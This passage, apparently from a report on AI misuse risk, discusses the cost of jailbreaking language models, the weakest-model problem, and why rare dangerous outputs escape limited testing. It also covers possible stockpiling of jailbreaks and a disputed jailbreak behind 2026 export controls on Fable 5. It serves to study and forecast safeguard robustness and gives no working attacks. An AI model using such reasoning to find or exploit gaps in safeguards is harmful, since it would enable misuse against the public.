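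An attacker can choose whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to break, so the lowest price of breaking one matters more than the average. If three equally useful models cost $14,000 each to break and a fourth costs $58, the average is over $10,000, but the attacker pays $58. These prices are for an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert using the same tools found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a less skilled attacker did.

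Testers can also miss failures that are rare but matter at scale. If one request in 10 million draws out dangerous information, testers who try 100,000 requests have only a 1% chance of seeing it happen, while a billion real requests would produce about 100 cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each request's probability of producing the bad behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the risk across far more requests.

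A lack of known attacks is weak reassurance. According to *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are saving jailbreaks for more capable models. If so, misuse could rise abruptly after a capability jump without any change in robustness. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, and that this is difficult once attackers have the model's weights.

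Robustness also affects whether a model stays on the market, though officials' beliefs about it may matter more than the measured level. The jailbreak behind the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 was disputed. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026), and a security researcher Willison cites said it amounted to asking the model to fix code. Anthropic suspended access even though its bug bounty had turned up no universal jailbreak.

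In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The June order didn't count toward this forecast because Fable 5 was already public. To forecast the next restriction, it would help to know both how robust a new model is and how much evidence of a jailbreak a government needs before it acts.
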